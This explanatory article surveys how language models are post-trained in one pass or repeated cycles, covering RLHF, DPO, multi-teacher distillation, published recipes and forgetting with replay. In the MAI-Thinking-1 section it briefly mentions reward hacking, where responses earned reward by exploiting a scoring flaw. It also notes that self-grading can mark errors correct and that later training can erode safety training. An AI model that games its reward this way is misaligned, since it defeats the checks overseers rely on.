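# Multi-cycle and single-pass training of language models: how repeated training changes behaviour, and how to keep watch on it

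## One pass, several passes, and the stages they are made of

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and produces text by sampling one token after another. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. Developers train a model in stages, each with its own data and measure of success, and a stage normally starts from the weights the previous stage produced. Some developers run every stage once, in a fixed order, and release the result. Others repeat stages. After training a model on human preferences, for example, they collect new preferences on its latest answers and train it again. Repeated training can repair faults, but it can also carry them from one round into the next.

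### The stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token across a varied body of text, and most of what it can later do depends on this stage. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on post-training, gives the example of a base model that continues a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals.

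Mid-training comes between pretraining and the later, smaller stages. Several works point out that the term has no agreed meaning. One of them, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), applies it to any intermediate phase, usually one that mixes general text with more specialised material such as code or mathematics. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as strengthening chosen skills, including reasoning and handling long documents, while keeping general competence.

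Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers train the model to reproduce example responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models, using about 13,000 prompts, with example responses written by hired labellers.

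People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and reward modelling makes use of this. Labellers compare responses, and developers train a separate reward model to score each response so that the difference between two scores predicts which one people choose. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, people are equally likely to prefer either of two responses with the same score. If one response leads by one point, the chance that people prefer it is about 73%, and if it leads by three points, about 95%.

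In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and it is least trustworthy on responses unlike those it saw in training. Hence the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The training objective is to maximise

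E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the model writes to it, r the reward model's score, π the model in training and π₀ the reference model. E means the average over prompts and responses. The KL divergence is itself an average, taken over the responses that the model in training produces:

KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

If the reference model gave a response a probability of 0.1 and the model now gives it 0.2, that response contributes log 2, or about 0.69. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the answers.

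The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes departure from the reference model. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With β at 1, a one-point advantage in reward therefore multiplies a response's odds against another by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which leaves very little of the reference model's preference between the two.

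In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert reports that many current recipes for reasoning models omit this penalty and that it is disappearing from recipes for agents (models that act through tools over many steps). In one such recipe that he worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero. Anyone judging a training schedule therefore needs to check whether the penalty was used.

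Direct preference optimisation (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimal solution to express the reward of a response as β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can train directly on pairs, raising the preferred answer's log-ratio relative to that of the rejected one. The formula still includes β and the reference model, π₀.

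Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program. A test suite runs the model's code, or a checker compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses this method because every prompt in its set could be checked this way, avoiding a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal.

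Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model. The student can imitate the teacher's text or, in on-policy distillation, write its own responses and learn from the teacher's probabilities at each token. According to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the standard on-policy objective sums KL(student ‖ teacher) over every token position in the student's responses. The student therefore gets a correction at each token, whereas RLHF usually gives one score for a whole response. A newer form uses several specialist teachers and sends each prompt to the teacher for its subject. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) found this form in a growing number of leading recipes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that distillation is often better understood as a way to preserve and transfer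 behaviour between stages than as mere compression. The transferred behaviour can include the teacher's faults.

### Pipelines and cycles

A single-pass pipeline runs each of its stages once, in a fixed order. It can still be long. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes one with eight post-training stages, starting with SFT, moving through reasoning, coding and agent training, and ending with RLHF. A multi-cycle schedule repeats earlier kinds of stage, usually with a stronger model, harder tasks or new data. Each run through the repeated group of stages is a cycle.

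The boundary between single-pass and multi-cycle training is less clear than the definitions suggest. *Rufus-Air* has several reinforcement learning stages, but each takes up a new kind of task, so this report still counts the recipe as linear. *Limite 1B* (2026) alternated reinforcement learning with SFT because long reinforcement learning runs became unstable and short SFT stages steadied them. It therefore returned to an earlier kind of stage without making the tasks harder.

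The single pass was partly a simplification from the beginning. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could keep repeating the reward-model and reinforcement learning steps, collecting new comparisons on the best current model, although most of their own comparisons came from the SFT models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the RLHF pipeline in production as "rarely a single pass", because preference data, safety policies and reward models keep changing. According to the RLHF Book, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds, and their developers have not published the full details. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell how many cycles a model has gone through.

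### Four meanings of repetition

"Repeating training" can mean passing over the same data again, and each complete pass is called an epoch. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) recounts that early large models mostly saw their pretraining text once, until good human-written text began to run short. About four epochs then became the rule of thumb, with diminishing returns after that, though a later model's developers reported gains from up to twelve epochs on synthetic data. The limit varies, and *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that the number of epochs at which a repeated token loses half its value rises with the amount of data per parameter. In SFT, the *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) team kept to roughly one epoch per dataset to maintain entropy, the spread of probability over different possible outputs. The model's behaviour doesn't change the data, so its errors don't enter them,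 however many epochs it trains for.

Multi-cycle training can also mean repeating the same kinds of stage, as in iterated RLHF. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain that as training changes the model, its responses stop resembling those the reward model was trained on. Training the reward model on new comparisons of the current model's responses reduces this mismatch, so repetition acts as a safeguard if the new judgements are sound.

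A different loop arises when developers train a model on its own outputs. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as an automated process in which each round "depends on and amplifies prior results". Although they have improvement in mind, their definition also allows bad results to be amplified. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the model's own responses too. How much that matters depends on how the responses are scored. A wrong program will fail a sound test suite however confident the model was, but a model that grades its own work may mark its mistakes as correct.

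Finally, developers can train a successor on its predecessor's outputs. DeepSeek first fine-tuned its reasoning model R1 on heavily filtered outputs from an earlier model, R1-Zero. Because R1 itself started from a base model, someone who traced only the weights would miss the text through which R1-Zero's habits could carry over.

A single schedule can do all of this at once, so "the model went through three rounds" means little unless we know what the rounds repeated.

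### What carries over

Weights, data and feedback can each carry over from one cycle to the next, and Wolf and colleagues treat them as separate design choices. For the weights, developers can continue from the last model (continual training), restart from the original one (reinitialised training) or blend the two. For the data, they can keep only the newest comparisons, pool all of them or sample from every round. For the feedback, they can use the latest reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.

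Starting each cycle from the previous cycle's model saves work, but Wolf and colleagues warn that the model may acquire undesirable behaviour that later cycles cannot remove. Reinitialising the model stops this behaviour from carrying over through the weights. It can still return if the pooled data include responses from earlier models, or if the reward model was trained on mistaken judgements of those responses.

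The reference model needs the same scrutiny. When each cycle uses its own starting point as the reference, the KL penalty restrains movement within that cycle but doesn't limit the total across cycles, so ten modest steps in one direction can take the model a long way from the original.

### How an error can build up

A simple recursion shows why the carry-over matters. Let d(k) be the deviation from intended behaviour after k cycles: for instance, how many percentage points too often a model agrees with a user's false claim. Then

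d(k+1) = g · d(k) + b

where b is the new error that each cycle adds and g is the share of the old error that it passes on. A share above 1 means that the cycle enlarges what it inherits. With b = 1 and a start from zero, the deviation grows as follows.

| g | After 1 cycle | After 3 cycles | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
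| 1.2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 26.0 |

When g is below 1, the deviation settles at b/(1 − g), which is 2 in the top row. When g is 1, it grows by b each cycle. When g is above 1, it compounds, and removing the source of new error does not stop the growth. If b were cut to zero after the tenth cycle, the deviation in the bottom row would still go from 26 to about 31 in the eleventh. Compounding is hard to detect early because after three cycles it differs from steady growth by only 0.6, which a noisy evaluation could easily miss.

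The factor g is illustrative and was not measured in any model. In a real schedule, it would differ between behaviours and change whenever the data or the reward changed. Still, researchers have derived all three patterns in simpler settings.

Two results on image generators have the settling form. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) studies a model that repeatedly reworks its own output. It proves that, near a memorised training image, the expected distance after one step is at most a fixed fraction of the previous distance plus a new error. The output approaches the image but stops getting closer at a minimum distance. In *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), where each generation learns from the previous one, the error stays within δ/(1 − κ) of a limiting distribution, which is b/(1 − g) with different symbols.

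*Context Collapse* (2026) is a theoretical study of self-training. In it, test error rises linearly when each round uses only newly generated data, but stays bounded when developers keep all the synthetic data from earlier rounds.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models how errors compound when wrong answers that a checker misses return as training labels. In the linear version of the model, the undetected error has no finite limit. A real error rate cannot exceed 100%, and a more realistic version levels off at a raised error rate. Over the eight rounds calculated, the spillover benefit from correcting visible errors still outweighed the reinforcement of hidden ones.

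## How released models repeat their training stages

Published recipes range from a single pass through two or three stages to six rounds of the same four steps. Until 2025, developers mostly repeated preference training, using new judgements of a newer model's outputs. In 2026, several large developers train separate specialist models and merge them, and at least one has gone through both steps twice.

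### From one pass to six rounds

Lambert and Timbers summarise the best-known training recipes up to 2025. In the table, rejection sampling means generating several responses to each prompt and keeping only the best, and RLVR stands for reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards.

| Model | Year | Post-training stages, in order | What the developer repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 2022 | SFT, reward model, RL | Nothing in the basic recipe |
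| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | SFT, then rejection sampling and RL | RLHF, over several rounds |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | Reward model, rejection sampling, SFT, DPO | All four steps, over six rounds |
| Tülu 3 (Ai2) | 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT, final RL | SFT and RL, twice each |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 2025 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Nothing within one variant |

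Of these models, Llama 3 repeats its training stages the most. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several responses per prompt, used the reward model to pick the good ones, and trained on them with SFT before moving to DPO. Each round used the best models from the previous one, so the model improved while the steps stayed the same. Meta used the reward model only to filter responses, because the recipe had no reinforcement learning stage.

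DeepSeek-R1's training returned to SFT with different data. The early SFT stage prepared the model for reinforcement learning. The later stage used filtered outputs from the model after reinforcement learning, which Lambert and Timbers describe as a way to distil and refine the behaviour learned during reinforcement learning. A final reinforcement learning stage followed.

Counting training runs can overstate how often a model repeated a stage, because some runs train separate variants. Ai2 took Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and RLVR separately for its "Think" and "Instruct" variants. *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes two reinforcement learning runs, one for each variant of that model, with harder mathematics in the training data for the variant that reasons at length. Each run starts from its own SFT checkpoint and the two never share weights, so they are two single passes and an error from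 one run can't carry over to the other.

### Why developers train specialists and merge them

Lambert and Timbers give several reasons for the change in 2026. Mixing mathematics, code and agent tasks in one reinforcement learning run eventually improves one capability while making another worse. Training on a single subject is well understood, and separate teams can do it in parallel. On-policy distillation had also matured enough to combine the results. When it uses several specialist teachers, it is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Xiaomi introduced MOPD in January 2026 with MiMo Flash V2, which used about six specialists.

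DeepSeek's models show the same change within one company. According to Lambert and Timbers, V3 had one SFT stage and one reinforcement learning stage, and R1 alternated between the two. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained six specialists with reinforcement learning, merged them through SFT on their outputs, and then ran reinforcement learning on all subjects together. For V4, released in April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and merged them with MOPD. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, is an exception to the pattern. Moonshot trained it with text-only SFT, then with a joint run of reinforcement learning on text and images.

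*Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) provides some evidence that subjects conflict when a model is trained on them together. Three reinforcement learning algorithms, each applied to a mixture of subjects, reached scores between 51.5 and 52.6 after 300 steps. Specialists trained on one subject at a time reached 57.4 with one algorithm and 59.3 with another. A student trained on the saved logs of specialists scored at least six points above every mixed run, so the advantage was not lost when the specialists were merged into one model. But the specialists' own training came on top of the student's 300 steps, so part of the advantage may be due to extra training.

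Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives a partial counterexample to the idea that subjects conflict when trained together. Microsoft trained its agent specialist on a mixture of agent tasks and single-answer problems in science, mathematics and coding. Adding the single-answer problems made training more stable and improved software engineering and tool use, while the agent tasks neither helped nor harmed performance on the single-answer problems. Whether subjects conflict therefore depends on the mixture, and a developer could test its own mixture before training ten specialists.

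### Nemotron 3 Ultra: two iterations of distillation

Nemotron 3 Ultra is an open model with 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) sets out its post-training in this order:

1. SFT on the base model, with a second part that adds very long documents.
2. One RLVR run over all subjects, including software engineering, search, mathematics, safety and chat. The result is the student.
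3. Training of more than ten specialist teachers, partly in parallel with the student.
4. A short warm-up, in which the student goes back to SFT on a little of the teachers' training data.
5. A first iteration of MOPD, which produces a model named MOPD1.
6. A second iteration. NVIDIA starts additional teachers from MOPD1, keeps using teachers from the first iteration, and distils all of them into the final model.

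NVIDIA adds specialists to the mixed RLVR run because, as the number of subjects grows, each contributes only a few examples to a training batch and its training signal weakens. NVIDIA runs a second iteration because a teacher that starts from a better student can specialise further, and the next merger can pass that gain back to the student. For subjects without a specialist, the student from step 2 acts as its own teacher, which preserves existing skills.

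The teachers start from different checkpoints. The software engineering teacher starts from the base model and has its own SFT. The office-work teacher starts from a checkpoint after general SFT, and the instruction-following teacher starts from the checkpoint after RLVR. Some teachers also go through training cycles of their own, which the phrase "two iterations" does not cover. The chat teacher had several rounds of RLHF, and after each one NVIDIA looked for weaknesses on internal chat tests and collected data to address them.

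The warm-up was added because teachers with very different SFT data did not merge well. The student's responses were apparently too unlike the data these teachers were trained on. On GDPVal, a test of professional office tasks, the distilled student scored 46.7 with the warm-up and 35.3 without it. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, it scored 44.4 with the warm-up and 33.0 without it. NVIDIA suggests that a common SFT stage for student and teachers might also solve the problem, but did not test this systematically. At least one return to SFT in this recipe may therefore be there to fix a problem caused by developing the models in parallel.

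### What the student learns at each token

The objective that MOPD maximises is

J = Σᵢ λᵢ · E[ Σₜ ( log πᵢ(yₜ | sₜ) − log π(yₜ | sₜ) ) ]

Here i runs over the subjects, and λᵢ is the weight of subject i. The student π writes a response y to a prompt from that subject, and πᵢ is the teacher for that subject. The token at position t is yₜ, and sₜ is the prompt plus all the tokens before it. E is again the average. At each position, raising J means lowering KL(student ‖ teacher).

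Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the student has written "17 × 6 =". The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 |
| 112 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.08 |
| 96 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |

The signal for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Training sharply lowers the probability of "112" if the student writes it, and raises the probability of "102" if the student writes that instead. The average signal, weighted by how often the student writes each token, is −0.61, so the KL divergence at this position is 0.61. The signal doesn't depend on whether the arithmetic is correct, so a teacher that strongly preferred "112" would train the student towards the wrong answer just as efficiently.

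The method also depends on what the student already tends to write. If a teacher's skill begins with a token that the student gives a probability of 0.0001, the student will write that token about once in 10,000 attempts, so the teacher will almost never reward it. NVIDIA offers this explanation for why distillation closed only 17% of the gap between student and teacher on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions. The reasoning teacher had learned from a large set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. The warm-up hardly improved the result.

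In NVIDIA's preliminary trials, matching the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position worked no better than scoring only the token that the student wrote, and it did worse on some agent tests. NVIDIA guesses that the teacher's probabilities become unreliable on unfamiliar text, and that matching all of them makes the student copy the noise.

### What the second iteration added

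NVIDIA published scores after each stage, which makes it possible to separate the two iterations.

| Benchmark | Before distillation | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.8 | 54.0 | 50.0 |
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 72.5 |
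| TauBench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 82.7 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 87.4 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.1 | 88.6 | 92.5 |
| HLE (hard academic questions) | 25.6 | 25.9 | 26.7 | 32.1 |
| OmniScience (not inventing answers) | 46.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 87.0 |
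| IFBench (following instructions) | 78.4 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Multi-Challenge (long conversations) | 60.3 | 62.8 | 63.8 | 63.3 |

The first iteration, including its warm-up, raised scores by an average of 8.1 points across the eleven benchmarks, and the second raised them by 1.2. Two large gains, on OmniScience and GDPVal, pull up the first average, but the median gain was also smaller in the second iteration, at 1.0 point compared with 4.3 in the first. In a separate comparison of its reasoning teacher, NVIDIA treats differences of up to one point as noise. By that standard, six of the eleven changes in the second iteration are noise, including a one-point drop in competitive programming.

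The second iteration had less room to improve on several benchmarks because the first had already closed most of the gap. On SWE-Bench Verified, only 2.4 points remained, and the second iteration recovered 1.6 of them. The final model also beat its teacher on Terminal Bench by four points. NVIDIA suspects that training on office work helped with the data-science tasks there, a benefit that a narrowly specialised model would not get.

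The size of the gain doesn't show what caused it, because the second iteration added new teachers and further training as well as repeating the distillation. Running the first iteration for longer might have raised some of the same scores.

### MAI-Thinking-1: alternating reinforcement learning and SFT

Microsoft AI built MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) by merging specialists without MOPD. It started with a mid-trained model that had not been trained on examples of written-out reasoning, and used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from it: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software engineering and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

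Within these long runs, Microsoft repeatedly collected responses the model had written during reinforcement learning, used them for SFT on a mid-trained checkpoint, and resumed reinforcement learning from the result. Training on about a million reasoning traces was enough for the checkpoint to match the model that had produced them. Far larger sets improved it little further and risked narrowing the range of outputs, which leaves later reinforcement learning with less to explore.

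Microsoft AI had practical reasons for going back:

- Some runs collapsed because small numerical differences built up between the software that generated responses and the software that trained the model. Returning to a checkpoint from shortly before the collapse often failed, since the damage was already in the weights.
- New pretrained or mid-trained models became available during the work. SFT on the old responses carried earlier progress over to them.
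- The first run used a special prompt to draw out reasoning. Microsoft moved the model to its normal chat format by changing the format of the SFT examples.
- Filters could remove responses that had earned their reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

Each return therefore changed the underlying model, the format or the selection of responses. The maximum response length also rose over the runs, from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Collapses forced fewer of these restarts as Microsoft improved its software. A developer whose system was stable from the start might need fewer cycles, so the number of restarts in this recipe is weak evidence of how many are useful for the model's behaviour.

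To merge the specialists, Microsoft AI trained one model on their responses for four epochs. Science, mathematics and coding made up 56% of the examples, agent tasks 11%, and helpfulness and safety 33%. Because worked solutions are long, the corresponding shares of tokens were 89%, 9% and 2%. Microsoft found that balancing the examples mattered and that the uneven token shares did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice.

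The last stage was light reinforcement learning on the merged model. It repeated most of the recipe used for the helpfulness and safety specialist, but allowed long responses and included a small share of science and coding problems. Without those two changes, performance on complex reasoning slowly declined. Microsoft AI says the stage improves safety, style and the handling of requests that the model should not refuse. Its account of the merger gives no before-and-after scores, so outsiders cannot measure the gain as they can for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

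### Going back to repair a loss

GLM-5, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, goes through SFT and then three reinforcement learning stages, for reasoning, for agent tasks, and for general style and human preferences. Each stage has a new purpose, so the recipe is linear up to this point. A final stage of on-policy distillation then goes back over what the earlier stages taught. *GLM-5* (2026) says this is meant to limit capability regression, in which later stages can erode skills from earlier ones, while keeping the gains of each stage.

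*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes repetition on a smaller scale. The model was already strong in mathematics and reasoning after DPO, so its developers used reinforcement learning only to improve instruction following. They then distilled from two teachers, using the resulting model for instruction-following prompts and a frozen copy of the DPO model for all others. Reinforcement learning ran only once, and the second round of training added the new skill to the older model without disturbing its other abilities.

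*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA repeated long-context training on Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. The company first extended the model to handle a million tokens of context, using 35 billion tokens of training. It then trained the model on 65.4 billion tokens of software engineering material, with contexts of at most 256,000 tokens. That stage improved coding, raising the SWE-bench Verified score with one particular agent program from 48.4% to 61.8% in a comparison that applied identical SFT to both checkpoints. But the model lost much of its ability with very long texts. NVIDIA went back to million-token training for another 9 billion tokens, and the score on RULER-1M, a long-context test, rose from 33.5 to 81.0.

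In this case, the second round of long-context training was short and meant only to reverse the loss from the coding stage, and a test run before and after shows that it worked. The result doesn't establish that repeating the training was the best plan, because mixing some million-token documents into the coding stage might have prevented the loss.

In post-training, Super goes through SFT, RLVR and RLHF, followed by specialist teachers for video, visual tools and alignment, and then MOPD. Lightning, a smaller related model with 30 billion parameters, goes through only one SFT stage and RLVR. NVIDIA presents this as a lighter pipeline for a smaller text-only model, so a linear recipe can still be a deliberate choice in 2026.

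### One pass against several at equal compute

None of the results above includes the control needed to learn whether repetition itself helps. A developer would have to start two runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data, feedback sources and total computation. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, one run would go through both iterations of distillation, and the other would have a single, longer iteration. The teachers in the second run would all start from the original student and receive as much training in total as those in the first. Repeating each run several times would show how much the scores vary by chance.

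The closest match is a small-model study, *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which compares two ways of combining specialists in tasks such as negotiation and scheduling: further reinforcement learning on the environments in sequence, and MOPD. After 60 steps of MOPD, the merged model had closed on average 92.6% of the gap between its starting point and the specialists, or 84.5% when surpluses in one environment could not offset shortfalls in another. Sequential reinforcement learning is meant to produce a stronger final model with much more training, so the two methods differ in the amount of training as well as in design. Both start after the specialists have been trained.

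Comparing training methods at equal compute requires care about what is counted. In Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of 4,864 chips generated responses and the other 768 updated the model, so a comparison that counted only the updates would miss most of the compute. Training steps are also a poor unit because batch sizes differ. A batch in NVIDIA's RLVR stage held 8,192 responses and a batch in MOPD held 1,024, although the MOPD responses could be longer. A fair comparison would also include the compute used to train the teachers and score the student's responses.

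Final scores cannot replace this experiment, because released models differ in almost everything else. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 scores 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding software engineering test, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super scores 51.8%. But MAI-Thinking-1 uses about three times as many parameters for each token and learned its skills without distillation from other companies' models, while Nemotron started from an earlier release and then trained for a trillion tokens to match a larger model. We therefore cannot tell from the one-point difference whether MOPD or alternating SFT is the better way to merge specialists. Similarly, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro in 66% of 527 comparisons of Chinese report writing, but we cannot tell from this result how much its ten or more specialists contributed.

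A list of stages doesn't show how much training took place. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on a model named Metis-1.6, describes a final stage of distillation from four specialist teachers in which the weights were updated only once. Because the learning rate was still warming up, that update moved the weights about 100 times less than a real run would have. An automatic clean-up had also deleted the reasoning specialist's best checkpoints, so a weaker one served as teacher. Scores still rose. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model went from 0% to 3.33% when answering without extended reasoning, a gain of one correct answer. On another competition, HMMT, it went from 12% to 21%. The model had barely changed, so these gains are hard to tell from luck. The corrected plan calls for 40 to 80 updates at the full learning rate, but a diagram of the recipe would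 look the same for both runs.

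## Going back over earlier data and skills

Zhipu and NVIDIA both added a training stage to recover skills that later training had damaged. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and have known since 1989 that a neural network can lose one task while learning the next. A developer can prevent it by keeping old material in the training data, or repair it afterwards by retraining the damaged skills.

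### Why later training damages earlier skills

A network uses the same weights for all its skills. Suppose that stage A has finished and stage B trains on new data alone. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, one small step changes the loss (the prediction error) on A by about

ΔL_A ≈ −η · ( ∇L_A · ∇L_B )

Each gradient ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. A step that helps B also helps A when their gradients point roughly the same way, but makes A worse when they point in opposing directions. Stage B's objective doesn't measure this harm to A.

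Training a model on new text can greatly reduce its accuracy on older text. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) further trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on passages that were new in recent versions of Wikipedia. Its accuracy on questions about the older text fell from 54.3% to 11.7%, while its accuracy on the new text rose only from 13.1% to 17.0%. A 3-billion-parameter model fell from 50.2% to 43.0% on the older text. The questions are multiple-choice, and guessing would score 25% if they have the usual four options. The smaller model scored below that on both texts after the training, so it may have failed partly because it did not answer in the expected form.

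Later training can also undo safety training. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following, in that order. In each stage, the model learned from a specialist by on-policy distillation. Its average safety score ended at 39.3, barely above the initial 38.9, although only 21 steps of instruction-following training came after the safety stage. The safety stage had worked, because the checkpoint saved right after it was later used as a teacher and helped bring the score back to 53.6.

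Some apparent forgetting is only a change in answer format. After Qiu's mathematics stage, scores fell from 46.7 to 35.6 on one reasoning test, MuSR, but rose from 54.1 to 63.2 on another, BBH. The model had started to put its final answers in a box, as in mathematics, and only the BBH scoring program checks for a box. Developers should read some of the failed answers before repeating a stage to restore a skill that seems lost.

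### Replaying old data

Replay means mixing earlier data into later training, so that the objective includes A again. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted defence. The developer has to choose how much to replay and which examples.

Atreya and colleagues kept replayed examples at a nominal 20% of each batch and varied which ones were chosen. Their scheduler uses SuperMemo-2, an algorithm written for people studying with flashcards. Each time an example comes up, the scheduler converts the model's prediction error on it into a recall grade out of 5. If an example keeps getting a 4, the successive waits before it returns are 1, 6, 15 and 38 steps. A grade below 3 resets the wait to 1 step.

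| Training data | Old-text accuracy, 1.1B model | Old-text accuracy, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| New text only | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| 20% old text, chosen at random | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| 20% old text, hardest examples first | 27.4% | not tested |
| 20% old text, scheduled reviews | 49.0% | 51.6% |

In the smaller model, random replay recovered about a third of the lost accuracy and scheduled replay recovered almost nine-tenths. Choosing the hardest examples gave the best accuracy on the new text, 38.8%, but recovered little accuracy on the old text. The evidence from the larger model is weaker because each score comes from 500 questions and has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The scheduler can also reassign unused places in a batch between old and new text, so the actual share of old text may have differed between methods.

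Replay can also help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment that moved some general text from the first stage of training to the second, without changing the total number of steps. With the best mixture, the model learned as much from its instruction data as it otherwise would have from 1.87 times the amount. The factor was 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

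The timing of new material matters even with replay. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* compares models trained on a specialist subject early in pretraining with models first trained on it later, and the early group kept its advantage at every level of replay tested. The replayed data must also exercise the skill at risk. NVIDIA's coding stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super included 20% pretraining text and 5% long-context data, but its sequences were too short to protect the model's skill with million-token texts.

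### Raising and lowering the learning rate again

Pretraining usually ends with a low learning rate, which lets the model settle. If a developer resumes training at that low rate, the model learns the new material slowly. The developer can instead raise the rate and lower it again, which researchers call re-warming and re-decay. But when the gradients conflict, a larger η does more damage to A per step, as the formula above shows.

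*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) tests this trade-off on models with 6 million parameters, which learned English to a fixed level of error and then Spanish. A lower learning rate in the Spanish stage reduced forgetting, though with diminishing returns, and so did a higher learning rate in the English stage. Mixing English text into the Spanish stage let the models learn Spanish at a high learning rate, in fewer steps, while forgetting little English. Released models are thousands of times larger, so the direction of these effects is a better guide than the specific learning rates.

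To limit early drift, NVIDIA began Super's trillion-token distillation at the lowest learning rate from the model's original pretraining and raised it tenfold over the first 200 billion tokens. It then lowered the rate over the remaining 800 billion. For the coding stage, it reset the rate and warmed it up to about twice the final pretraining rate. The short stage that restored lost long-context ability ran at less than half of that.

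### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

A saved checkpoint can replace old answers by serving as the teacher in on-policy distillation on old prompts. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". The last training stage of *GLM-5* uses the final checkpoints of the earlier stages as teachers and takes its prompts from those teachers' reinforcement learning data.

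Qiu compares two ways of using old checkpoints. In the first, the model from the previous stage teaches the older subjects during each new stage, so the developer needs to keep only one old model. In the second, which resembles Zhipu's method, the developer saves a snapshot after every stage and adds a final recovery stage with all the snapshots as teachers. Two further runs trained on all five subjects together, with every specialist available from the start.

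| Schedule | Training steps | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| One subject after another, no replay | 104 | 42.9 |
| The same, with 7 replay steps in each later stage | 132 | 46.7 |
| The same, with 7 replay steps per earlier subject in each stage | 174 | 49.0 |
| One subject after another, then recovery from snapshots | 139 | 48.6 |
| All subjects mixed, one pass | 104 | 48.7 |
| All subjects mixed, two passes | 208 | 49.0 |

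The differences among the last four rows are within the noise of the evaluation. Going back therefore repaired nearly all the damage, but one mixed pass avoided most of it with no extra steps. Mixing requires all the specialists at once, though, and a developer who adds skills to a released model may no longer have the earlier specialists.

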